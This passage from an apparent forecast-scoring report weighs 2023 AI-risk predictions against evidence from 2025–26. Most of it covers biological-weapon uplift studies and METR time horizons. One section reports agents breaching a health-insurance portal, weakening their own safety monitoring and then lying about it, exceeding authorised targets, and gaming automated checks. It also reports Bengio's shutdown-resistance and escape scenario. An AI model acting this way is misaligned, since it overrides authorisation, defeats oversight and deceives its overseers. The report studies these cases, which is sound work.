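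OpenAI took much the same position two months later. Its "High" level for biology means that a model could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful assistance that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI placed o3 below that level and said it expected upcoming models to reach it. It conceded that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. In July it classed ChatGPT agent as High but said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. It reasoned that earlier models were already close to the High level, and that several small improvements could together take a model past it without any single test showing this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as a good example of precaution.

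Installing safeguards before proving that a model is dangerous is sensible, but it shows only that the company could not rule the danger out.

Poor tests make that outcome more likely because they leave more in doubt. Anthropic saw clearly better performance from Opus 4 than from Sonnet 3.7 on some of its weapons-related proxy tasks, which is some evidence that Opus 4 had the ability but doesn't establish it.

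Anthropic's wording had become firmer by 2026, though not consistently. In the summary of its September system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. Later in the card, it called this "difficult to say with full confidence" and described its treatment of earlier models as conservative. After the test results, it concluded only that the model "may" cross the threshold. For the slightly older Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, whereas Amodei's forecast concerned novices.

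For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ruled out a higher level, at which a model could stand in for the few specialists able to develop a new weapon. GPT-6 Astra scored below the provisional thresholds on all four of OpenAI's current tests for its own higher level, "Critical".

Both companies restrict what the public can get from these models. Anthropic sells Fable with filters that block sensitive biology and gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos, the same model with looser limits. Anthropic explains on its product page for the November release, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that it does this because the model's abilities in areas such as biology are advanced enough to be misused to create dangerous weapons. The filters also block legitimate work because, according to Anthropic, people with bad intentions can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

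Once the safeguards are in place, a company has less reason to find out whether a model needs them. Anthropic states in the September card that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections already exist. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's biological risk assessment of Mythos 5.1, observed that the assessment focuses on whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers. Anthropic may therefore never firmly answer Amodei's question about novices.

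### Anthropic's part in confirming the forecast

Amodei's company conducted the 2023 study, defined the ASL-3 threshold, decided when to act on it and published several of the scores above. It also has a commercial interest in making AI seem powerful. A sceptic can reasonably refuse to count any of this as confirmation.

The case for the knowledge claim does not depend on Anthropic's evidence. OpenAI, a competitor, found that models beat most experts on tests it had built with other partners. SecureBio ran its own tests on GPT-6 Astra. Reflection is perhaps the most useful source, because it was releasing an open-weight model and had good reason to want reassuring results. It still reported that its model, Beam, scored 52 per cent on the text-only virology questions, compared with 21.1 per cent for experts.

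This independence is limited because SecureBio wrote most of the tests that the companies share. If its questions don't measure well what an attacker lacks, several sets of results have the same flaw. OpenAI also named the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as partners in June 2025 but gave no results from either, so the partnerships alone don't confirm anything. None of the later tests repeats Anthropic's 2023 study, so Amodei's account of the starting point remains unchecked.

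### Models without a gatekeeper

When a model runs only on a company's servers, testers can meet Amodei's condition about guardrails by using a version trained not to refuse. The condition is easier to meet in practice with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing, and the filters on the company's servers don't apply to the downloaded copy.

All 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* beat the expert reference on the human pathogen test, with scores from 48.3 to 61 per cent. One of them was GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, almost a year before the period covered by Amodei's forecast ended. A model with this level of knowledge was therefore available within that period, and no company could withdraw it.

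Many of these models refuse few high-risk biology requests, even before anyone alters them. Reflection gave each one 398 such requests, all of which a model should decline under SecureBio's policy for general users. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 per cent, Beam 64.6 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B 61.3 per cent. The other ten refused 35.9 per cent or less. The test measured only whether the models would answer, not whether their answers were correct or useful.

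Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because it concluded that Beam does not add to the danger from comparable open models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can help someone do, regardless of what else is available. Beam's rating is therefore not evidence against Amodei's forecast, since Beam would get the same rating if equally capable open models were widespread.

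### Verdict: held in part

Amodei was right that models without safeguards would be able to supply specialist biological knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. By July 2026, their written answers matched or exceeded those of a typical expert on several tests by different organisations, and some of these models were free to download.

The tests do not show that models can fill in "all the missing pieces". Even the September 2026 models got about four in ten VCT questions wrong, and specialists still found errors that a novice would probably miss. Current models give far more complete answers than the systems Amodei described in 2023, but they are still unreliable.

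The word "all" in the sentence Amodei submitted is stricter than "as much as a specialist could supply". The looser reading is a fair account of the danger, since no human expert gets everything right either, and it could justify a plain "held". Anthropic could help settle the matter by giving independent biosecurity experts the list of missing pieces from 2023 and letting them test a current model against it.

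## Biological weapons: controlled trials with novices

Amodei's claim that AI could let many more people carry out a large-scale biological attack should be tested on people. Letting volunteers attempt a real attack would be unethical, so researchers give them safer tasks, such as writing a plan that nobody will carry out or doing laboratory work with harmless materials.

In a typical trial, researchers randomly give some participants AI plus the internet and the others the internet alone. Graders score everyone's work, ideally without knowing who had AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and effort, so if the AI group does clearly better, AI is the likely reason. Researchers call this improvement uplift.

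### Early exercises with 2023 models

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the think tank RAND in which twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in one of four scenarios. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models from summer 2023. Experts in biology and security rated the plans. The teams with AI scored slightly lower on average, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the experts rated no plan satisfactory.

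This was a poor test of what AI can do without safeguards. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. Most participants also weren't novices, since the suggested make-up of each team included someone with biology experience. RAND added two teams with little knowledge of biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last of the 15. The highest score went to another extra team, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards. Their biology score came mainly from careful reading of published research, and their plan skipped a review stage that had lowered the other teams' scores.

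OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Each person did five written research tasks, and half of each group had GPT-4. The biologists and the students both did a little better with GPT-4, and the biologists gained more, but neither gain was statistically significant, so chance could explain them. Only the biologists' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions directly, so the students' result may understate how much an unrestricted model would have helped them.

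Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that nobody should treat either study as conclusive. The studies also do not count against the forecast, because Amodei himself considered the 2023 models unreliable.

### Planning and problem-solving since 2025

Anthropic ran its own trials in 2025, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later with Claude 4 models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trials showed notable uplift and contributed to the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. The paper also criticizes earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with as few as eight to ten participants. In March 2025, before it released Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that even the best plan contained critical mistakes that would make it fail in the real world.

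Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. The problems came from eight sets, including the virology and human pathogen tests that companies give to their models. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time.

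This is the clearest positive result so far, but *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, puts the underlying accuracy at roughly 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, so novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong. Much of the result also depends on a few people, because ten of the participants did all the written questions, alternating between having AI and not having it.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports a much larger planning trial with an unreleased model. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Of the 527 participants, 139 worked on biology. They had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Some planned with AI from the start, some never had it, and others wrote a plan without AI and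 then revised it with AI. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with.

The researchers found no material uplift in biology, though they did find it for radiological weapons, and Amazon added safeguards before release. Their standard was demanding: on at least one measure of quality, AI had to make a statistically significant difference of at least a tenth of the scale for both new and revised plans, so a model that helped a lot with only new plans would not have met it. Even so, biology showed the least uplift of the four fields, which would be surprising if the model supplied everything a novice lacks.

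### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Trials that test only planning leave out the manual work. Los Alamos National Laboratory worked with OpenAI on moving these evaluations from written tasks into the laboratory, and later ran a pilot with ten novices, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025.

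The trial's 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All of them had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. Over eight weeks they worked alone, with harmless materials, on basic tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave them objectives and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

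Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The table compares this result with those of the other trials.

| Trial | Participants | AI models | Work | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 36, in 12 teams | Summer 2023 | Attack plans | −0.22 on a 9-point scale (about −1.2 to +0.8) |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | GPT-4 | Written research tasks | +0.88 and +0.25 on a 10-point accuracy scale (neither significant) |
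| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Mostly mid-2025 | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 in biology | Unreleased model | Attack plans | Below the threshold for material uplift |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Mid-2025 | Laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the completion rate (0.24 to 2.62) |

The interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The RAND interval is calculated from the difference and t-value in RAND's report. The laboratory trial's interval is wide, with the completion rate anywhere from three quarters lower with AI to two and a half times as high.

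Other results from the same trial were more favourable to AI. In the task of growing human cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

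### How a trial can miss a real effect

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With 75 people in each group, that would be about 14 successes against 30, a gap that would be easy to detect. The tasks were much harder than expected.

If AI doubled a novice's chance of finishing, from 6.6 per cent to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would typically produce about five successes in the internet group and ten in the AI group. But if AI made no difference and 15 people were going to finish anyway, random assignment alone would put at least ten of them in the AI group about 14 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5 per cent before they call a result significant, so they would have to report no significant difference even though AI had doubled the success rate. With five successes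 in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

Hong and colleagues calculated their trial's statistical power, which is the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size. At the success rates they observed, the power was about 36 per cent for a doubling of the odds of success and 73 per cent for a tripling.

The trial had too little statistical power to rule out a benefit from AI, but that isn't evidence of one. Slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it.

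### Why knowledge did not turn into finished work

Both the knowledge tests and the trials show that models have specialist knowledge that novices lack, and that novices who can consult a model do better on specialist questions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a commentary by one of the trial's authors, who noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The AI group had o3 but got no significant benefit on the core laboratory tasks. According to the commentary, this result surprised most experts and forecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

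Zhang and colleagues found a large effect and Hong and colleagues didn't. Their participants had much the same models, so the age of the models can't explain the difference. But the tasks were very different. Someone in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model and then carry out the advice by hand.

Many people attribute the gap to tacit skill, the know-how that people pick up by doing a job and find hard to put into words, but the evidence is mixed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a healthy culture or a careful hand movement looks like. However, growing cells was expected to depend on tacit skill more than any other task, and more than half of the internet group managed it. AI also seemed to help most with that task.

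The novices did worse at assembling DNA, partly because the models gave them bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group chose the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested a lack of hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate was 41 per cent among those 29, compared with 21 per cent among the original 56. People who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, choosing materials required no manual skill, and wrong choices stopped many people before their laboratory technique mattered.

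In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that inexperience is a weak defence against misuse, because the simplest routes need only basic laboratory skills. They draw on their team's years of laboratory work, which is useful but doesn't show how quickly a novice with AI could learn those skills.

Another possibility is that novices don't use AI as effectively as they could, a problem researchers call weak elicitation. The strongest evidence comes from the trial by Zhang and colleagues, where models working alone often beat the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. However, people who used AI more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and previous experience with AI or biology made no detectable difference to how much AI helped.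 These comparisons are too small to rule out weak elicitation, but they don't suggest that using the models more would have fixed the problem.

Better models might help novices more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and that they handle poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. Some of what looked like weak elicitation may therefore have been a fault in the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that calls the laboratory evidence mixed, also describes work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live human virus. Accurate guidance is necessary, but only a comparison of novices with and without it would show how many more people could do the work.

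No published trial has yet put novices in a laboratory with 2026 models, partly because such trials take a long time. According to the METR commentary, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The University of Virginia has received $3.4 million to study how test scores relate to real laboratory ability, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). Automation could also reduce the skill a user needs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Chinese laboratory where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. But people built and supplied that laboratory, and its developers did not measure how much it would help a novice.

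The trials could also overstate or understate what real attackers could do. Active Site gave participants a working laboratory and let them tackle the tasks separately, which made the work easier than starting from nothing. But it limited them to four hours a day for eight weeks and banned outside study, restrictions that a determined person would not face.

### The verdict on each reading

The ability claim failed on the evidence available by 6 December 2026 if "fill in all the missing pieces" is taken literally, to mean that AI would supply whatever a novice lacks for a large-scale attack. The best novice plan in Anthropic's early 2025 trial had critical mistakes, Amazon's participants gained nothing material in biology, and about 95 per cent of the AI group in the laboratory trial didn't finish a simplified set of core tasks. No one had tested the strongest models of July 2026 in the same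 way, and such a trial could still overturn this verdict.

If the phrase means meaningful uplift, the claim was partly right. AI made novices much better at solving specialist problems on a computer, but nobody has shown that it makes them much better at finishing the laboratory work.

How much uplift counts as meaningful is partly a matter of judgement. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The pooled estimate from 2025 was a 1.42-fold uplift, and the top of its range was well below fivefold.

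Evidence from people who already have some training gives the looser reading more support. Amodei wrote about a wider range of actors, which would include biologists who know nothing about weapons. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. No comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists has appeared, even though they need less help than novices and would probably be the first people AI made capable of an attack.

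## Autonomous agents: tests on real tasks

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The example at the 2023 hearings was AutoGPT, software that let an ordinary chatbot act on the internet. Some witnesses expected such systems to become more capable, and some feared that people would eventually lose control of them.

### AutoGPT at the hearings

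On 16 May 2023, Gary Marcus told senators that AutoGPT's internet access, its ability to write code and its "increased powers of automation" might well have "drastic and difficult to predict security consequences", according to Hendrix's transcript. He did not say what the consequences would be or when they would occur. He next spoke about criminals creating "counterfeit people", so he was probably thinking partly of deliberate misuse, which the section on cyberattacks covers.

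Amodei was less worried about the current systems when he testified that July. He said that AutoGPT used chatbots that nobody had designed as agents, and that such systems were "not particularly effective at that yet" but might be "a taste of the future". He saw little danger in them so far, but found the direction "quite concerning".

He was less definite about when truly autonomous models would become dangerous. He placed those risks somewhat beyond the two to three years he gave for biological ones. Near the end of the hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript, he said the risks of autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human help, would come "some unspecified period after" that.

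Bengio wrote that AutoGPT showed how easily people could let a chatbot act online "without a human in the loop". He worried more about an AI system with a goal that required it to keep running, because it might conclude that it must not be turned off and come into conflict with anyone who tried. He wrote that this kind of loss of control "could emerge in as little as a few years". He also asked whether it would be impossible for a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account to break into other computers, copy itself to avoid shutdown and pay people to help it. These questions were rhetorical, so they get no verdict, but they illustrate what he meant by losing control.

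Stuart Russell proposed a compulsory kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or replicated itself. This was a recommendation, so it gets no verdict either. It is still useful for scoring because Russell named two events that an investigator could check.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, introduced the best-known measure of agent ability, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

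METR first pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it estimates how long the task would take.

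The agent then attempts each task six times, and software checks whether it succeeded. METR's staff also look for attempts that passed the check by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, on which the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

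where $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is exactly one half.

A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for most work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 1.5 hours for the best public models of early 2026. These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.67. On that curve, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would fail about one in six tasks that take a person an hour.

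The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work unattended. When agents complete a task, they usually do it several times faster than people. METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, as a new contractor would, so an experienced employee might do the same work much faster.

### From minutes to a working week

GPT-4, the leading public model when these witnesses testified, had a horizon of only a few minutes. Two years later, in March 2025, METR's post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) said that agents still could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. METR thought they struggled more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

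Progress after that was fast. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's authors. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that the next version, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours.

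By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and it warned that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

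| Period | Model | 50% time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | A few minutes | Bloom and colleagues |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | AXRP |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | Cotra |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Faisal |

The range for Opus 4.6 is a 95 per cent confidence interval. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the results at random many times, refitting the curve each time and measuring how much the estimate varies. The interval is wide because the suite had few very long tasks and Opus 4.6 could do most of the suite. The results were about equally consistent with a model that could manage tasks lasting most of a working day and one that could manage tasks lasting more than a week.

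The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty, because METR treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption, and the intervals became 14 per cent wider. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is much better established than any single entry in the table.

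The same proportional increase in task length does not always mean the same increase in difficulty, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth after 2023 probably looks more impressive in the table than it was.

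The later growth surprised even people who follow these figures closely. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, the November result is at about her 80th percentile.

### Office software and real jobs

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check. Computer-use tests are a bit closer to office work, since the agent has to operate ordinary programs through the screen, as a person would. On one of these tests, OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took roughly 75 minutes.

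The most realistic tests use work that someone would otherwise pay a person to do, such as freelance projects or an employee's assignments, and judge whether the result is good enough to accept. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

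OpenAI has measured its agents on its own research. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents finished 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so success on tasks of a few days was evidently far from routine.

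The figures are worse at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates from benchmarks to an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for its internal work, which implies that OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes. I would not put much weight on the ratio, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation and not a METR measurement, but the 12-minute estimate is striking even without the comparison.

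 Delegated work is messier than a benchmark, and some of those jobs may have been impossible for anyone.

Models seem to be particularly weak at judgement. One task in METR's November update had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems with checkable answers, such as code and mathematics, but such training is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

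### When agents went beyond their instructions

Companies now run agents on real systems, and some agents have done things nobody asked for. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the 16th of that month, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

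Two later cases concern human control more directly. ABC News reported in October 2026 that agents at OpenAI had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the behavior could be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The nineteen cases establish that such behaviour happens, but not how often. They come from one company's disclosures, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks its agents attempted. A company that looks harder for misbehaviour, or is more open about it, will also publish more cases.

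Controlled tests can measure how often a model exceeds its authorisation, at least under artificial conditions. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a big improvement on this test, but it is less certain to carry over to unfamiliar situations, because OpenAI designed the test around a kind of failure it already knew about.

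Cheating on benchmarks is a milder form of the same problem. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. An agent that exploits a flaw in the automated check can pass it without doing the task.

### Verdicts on usefulness, disobedience and escape

**The forecast that agents would become useful held.** A reasonable criterion is that agents complete professional tasks of several hours about half the time. They met it on METR's tasks by the end of 2025 and came close on OpenAI's internal research in 2026. Anyone who requires the reliability of a good employee would say the forecast has not come true yet, and Hong's results would support them. Amodei was right about the direction when the agents of the time barely worked, but he deserves only modest credit because his phrase "a taste of the future"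 fits either standard and has no deadline.

**The forecast that agents would act outside their instructions held.** The Medicare breach alone would be enough to confirm it. Marcus's warning as a whole cannot be scored, because "drastic" has no threshold. A breach of a national health insurer's portal sounds drastic, but its direct effects were minor. His claim that the consequences would be hard to predict has better support, since OpenAI could not fully explain its own agents' behaviour even afterwards.

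Amodei's related forecast, that a system would pass its safety tests and then turn out to be unsafe, came true. OpenAI built a new test after the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that its earlier tests had missed something important.

Bengio's forecast of agents permanently escaping human control can't be scored as worded, because it sets no latest date. The natural criterion is an AI system that keeps running against its operators' wishes and that nobody can shut down. No such case was publicly known by 6 December 2026. If his five-year figure for human-level AI were used as the deadline, the verdict would be open.

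"Loss of control" is also ambiguous. It could mean a single agent that resists shutdown for an hour, or a permanent change in who is in charge. Bengio described a conflict that begins when somebody tries to turn a system off, which could lead to either outcome. An agent that weakens its own monitoring makes such a conflict harder for people to win, so the OpenAI cases are some evidence that his concern was reasonable, though they are much less serious than the outcome he feared.

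Amodei's timing is similarly hard to score because it depends on what he meant by "truly autonomous" risks. If they include an agent breaking into a system on its own initiative, they arrived in June 2026, slightly sooner than the "more than" three years he suggested. If he meant self-replication, as his closing answer implies, no publicly known case contradicts him, and "some unspecified period" gives no date to check. Russell's two triggers would have made scoring much easier. An agent has broken into someone else's computer system, but none is publicly known to have copied itself beyond its operators' reach.

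## Predicted abilities and limits: benchmarks and research results

The witnesses also disagreed about how well AI would reason and do research. Amodei expected it to contribute a great deal to science within a few years, while Marcus, LeCun and Russell stressed the limits of 2023 systems. Much of what the sceptics told senators described only those systems, so scorers need to separate these descriptions from the sceptics' forecasts before scoring the forecasts.

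### Amodei's science forecast

Amodei wrote that in two to three years AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights" across "broad swaths of many" science and engineering disciplines. He based his warnings about weapons on this forecast, since skills that help a scientist can also help an attacker. The forecast period ended on 25 July 2026.

Parts of the sentence commit him to very little. "May" allows for the opposite outcome, and AI could "facilitate" an insight just by doing calculations for the person who had it. "Broad swaths of many" disciplines commits him to much more. In the next sentence he dropped the hedge and wrote that this "will cause a revolution in technology and scientific discovery". Elsewhere in the statement, he claimed that AI might become much better at science and engineering in the same period, and that it could greatly accelerate treatments for diseases such as cancer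 "in the next few years".

A fair test of the main claim is whether, by the deadline, AI had played a substantial part in results that specialists in several unrelated fields rank among their field's major advances. The results must also come from systems newer than the testimony. This excludes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry but dates from 2020. Because Amodei forecast insights, the date of each result, not the date of the model behind it, decides whether it met the deadline.

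### What the sceptics described and what they predicted

In May 2023 Marcus told senators about the "inherent unreliability" of current systems. One chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. According to Hendrix's transcript, Marcus said that people looking back in 20 years would find the AI of 2023 really unreliable, unable to plan properly and limited in its reasoning. This implies an optimistic forecast, because the 2023 systems would look so bad only if later ones were much better.

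LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took a similar view that September in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023). He wrote that language models had "limited abilities to reason" and that even the most powerful AI was far from human intelligence "as the technology exists today". He also admitted that their performance had surprised him and others in the field. At the hearing he said more bluntly that language models could not reason or plan at all, and that what looked like planning was closer to retrieving a plan from memory and adapting it.

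LeCun then made a forecast that people quote less often. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's record, he expected progress on planning and reasoning "over the next decade, probably". He thought it would come from "very different" systems that did more than produce one word after another, though he couldn't say exactly when they would appear. He also warned that it would be a mistake to extrapolate from the limitations of current models, which people do when they quote his remarks about reasoning as a prediction about 2026.

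*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* gave the most detailed sceptical account. Russell called language models "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle" and explained why he thought they were not the whole of it. He said that their only memory was the text in front of them, and that they passed their input through a fixed number of layers before producing output, so they could not process a harder question for longer. He added that they still got long additions wrong despite millions of examples in their training data.

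Russell thought more data and computing power alone were unlikely to lead to AGI. He thought several conceptual breakthroughs were missing, including a consistent internal model of the world, cumulative learning and long-term planning. He gave no dates for these and warned senators against complacency. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

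These statements were mostly accurate descriptions of 2023. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, a model newer than any the witnesses discussed, solved 12 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. LeCun went too far with one example, telling senators that "we don't have self-driving cars" when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in a limited area of Phoenix.

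Other witnesses played down AI in ways that are harder to test. Rumman Chowdhury told the House Science Committee that "we are so far away from a Terminator", according to Hendrix, but gave no date or measure of distance. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified alongside LeCun, said that technologies like AI take decades to affect productivity. His forecast is about the economy, so it could be right even if the models became highly capable. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". The forum was not a hearing, so his statement gets no verdict.

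### Olympiad mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam

Marcus told the committee that the more of a test a model has seen in training, the less its score shows about how it handles something new. Olympiad problems are a good check because their setters write new ones each year.

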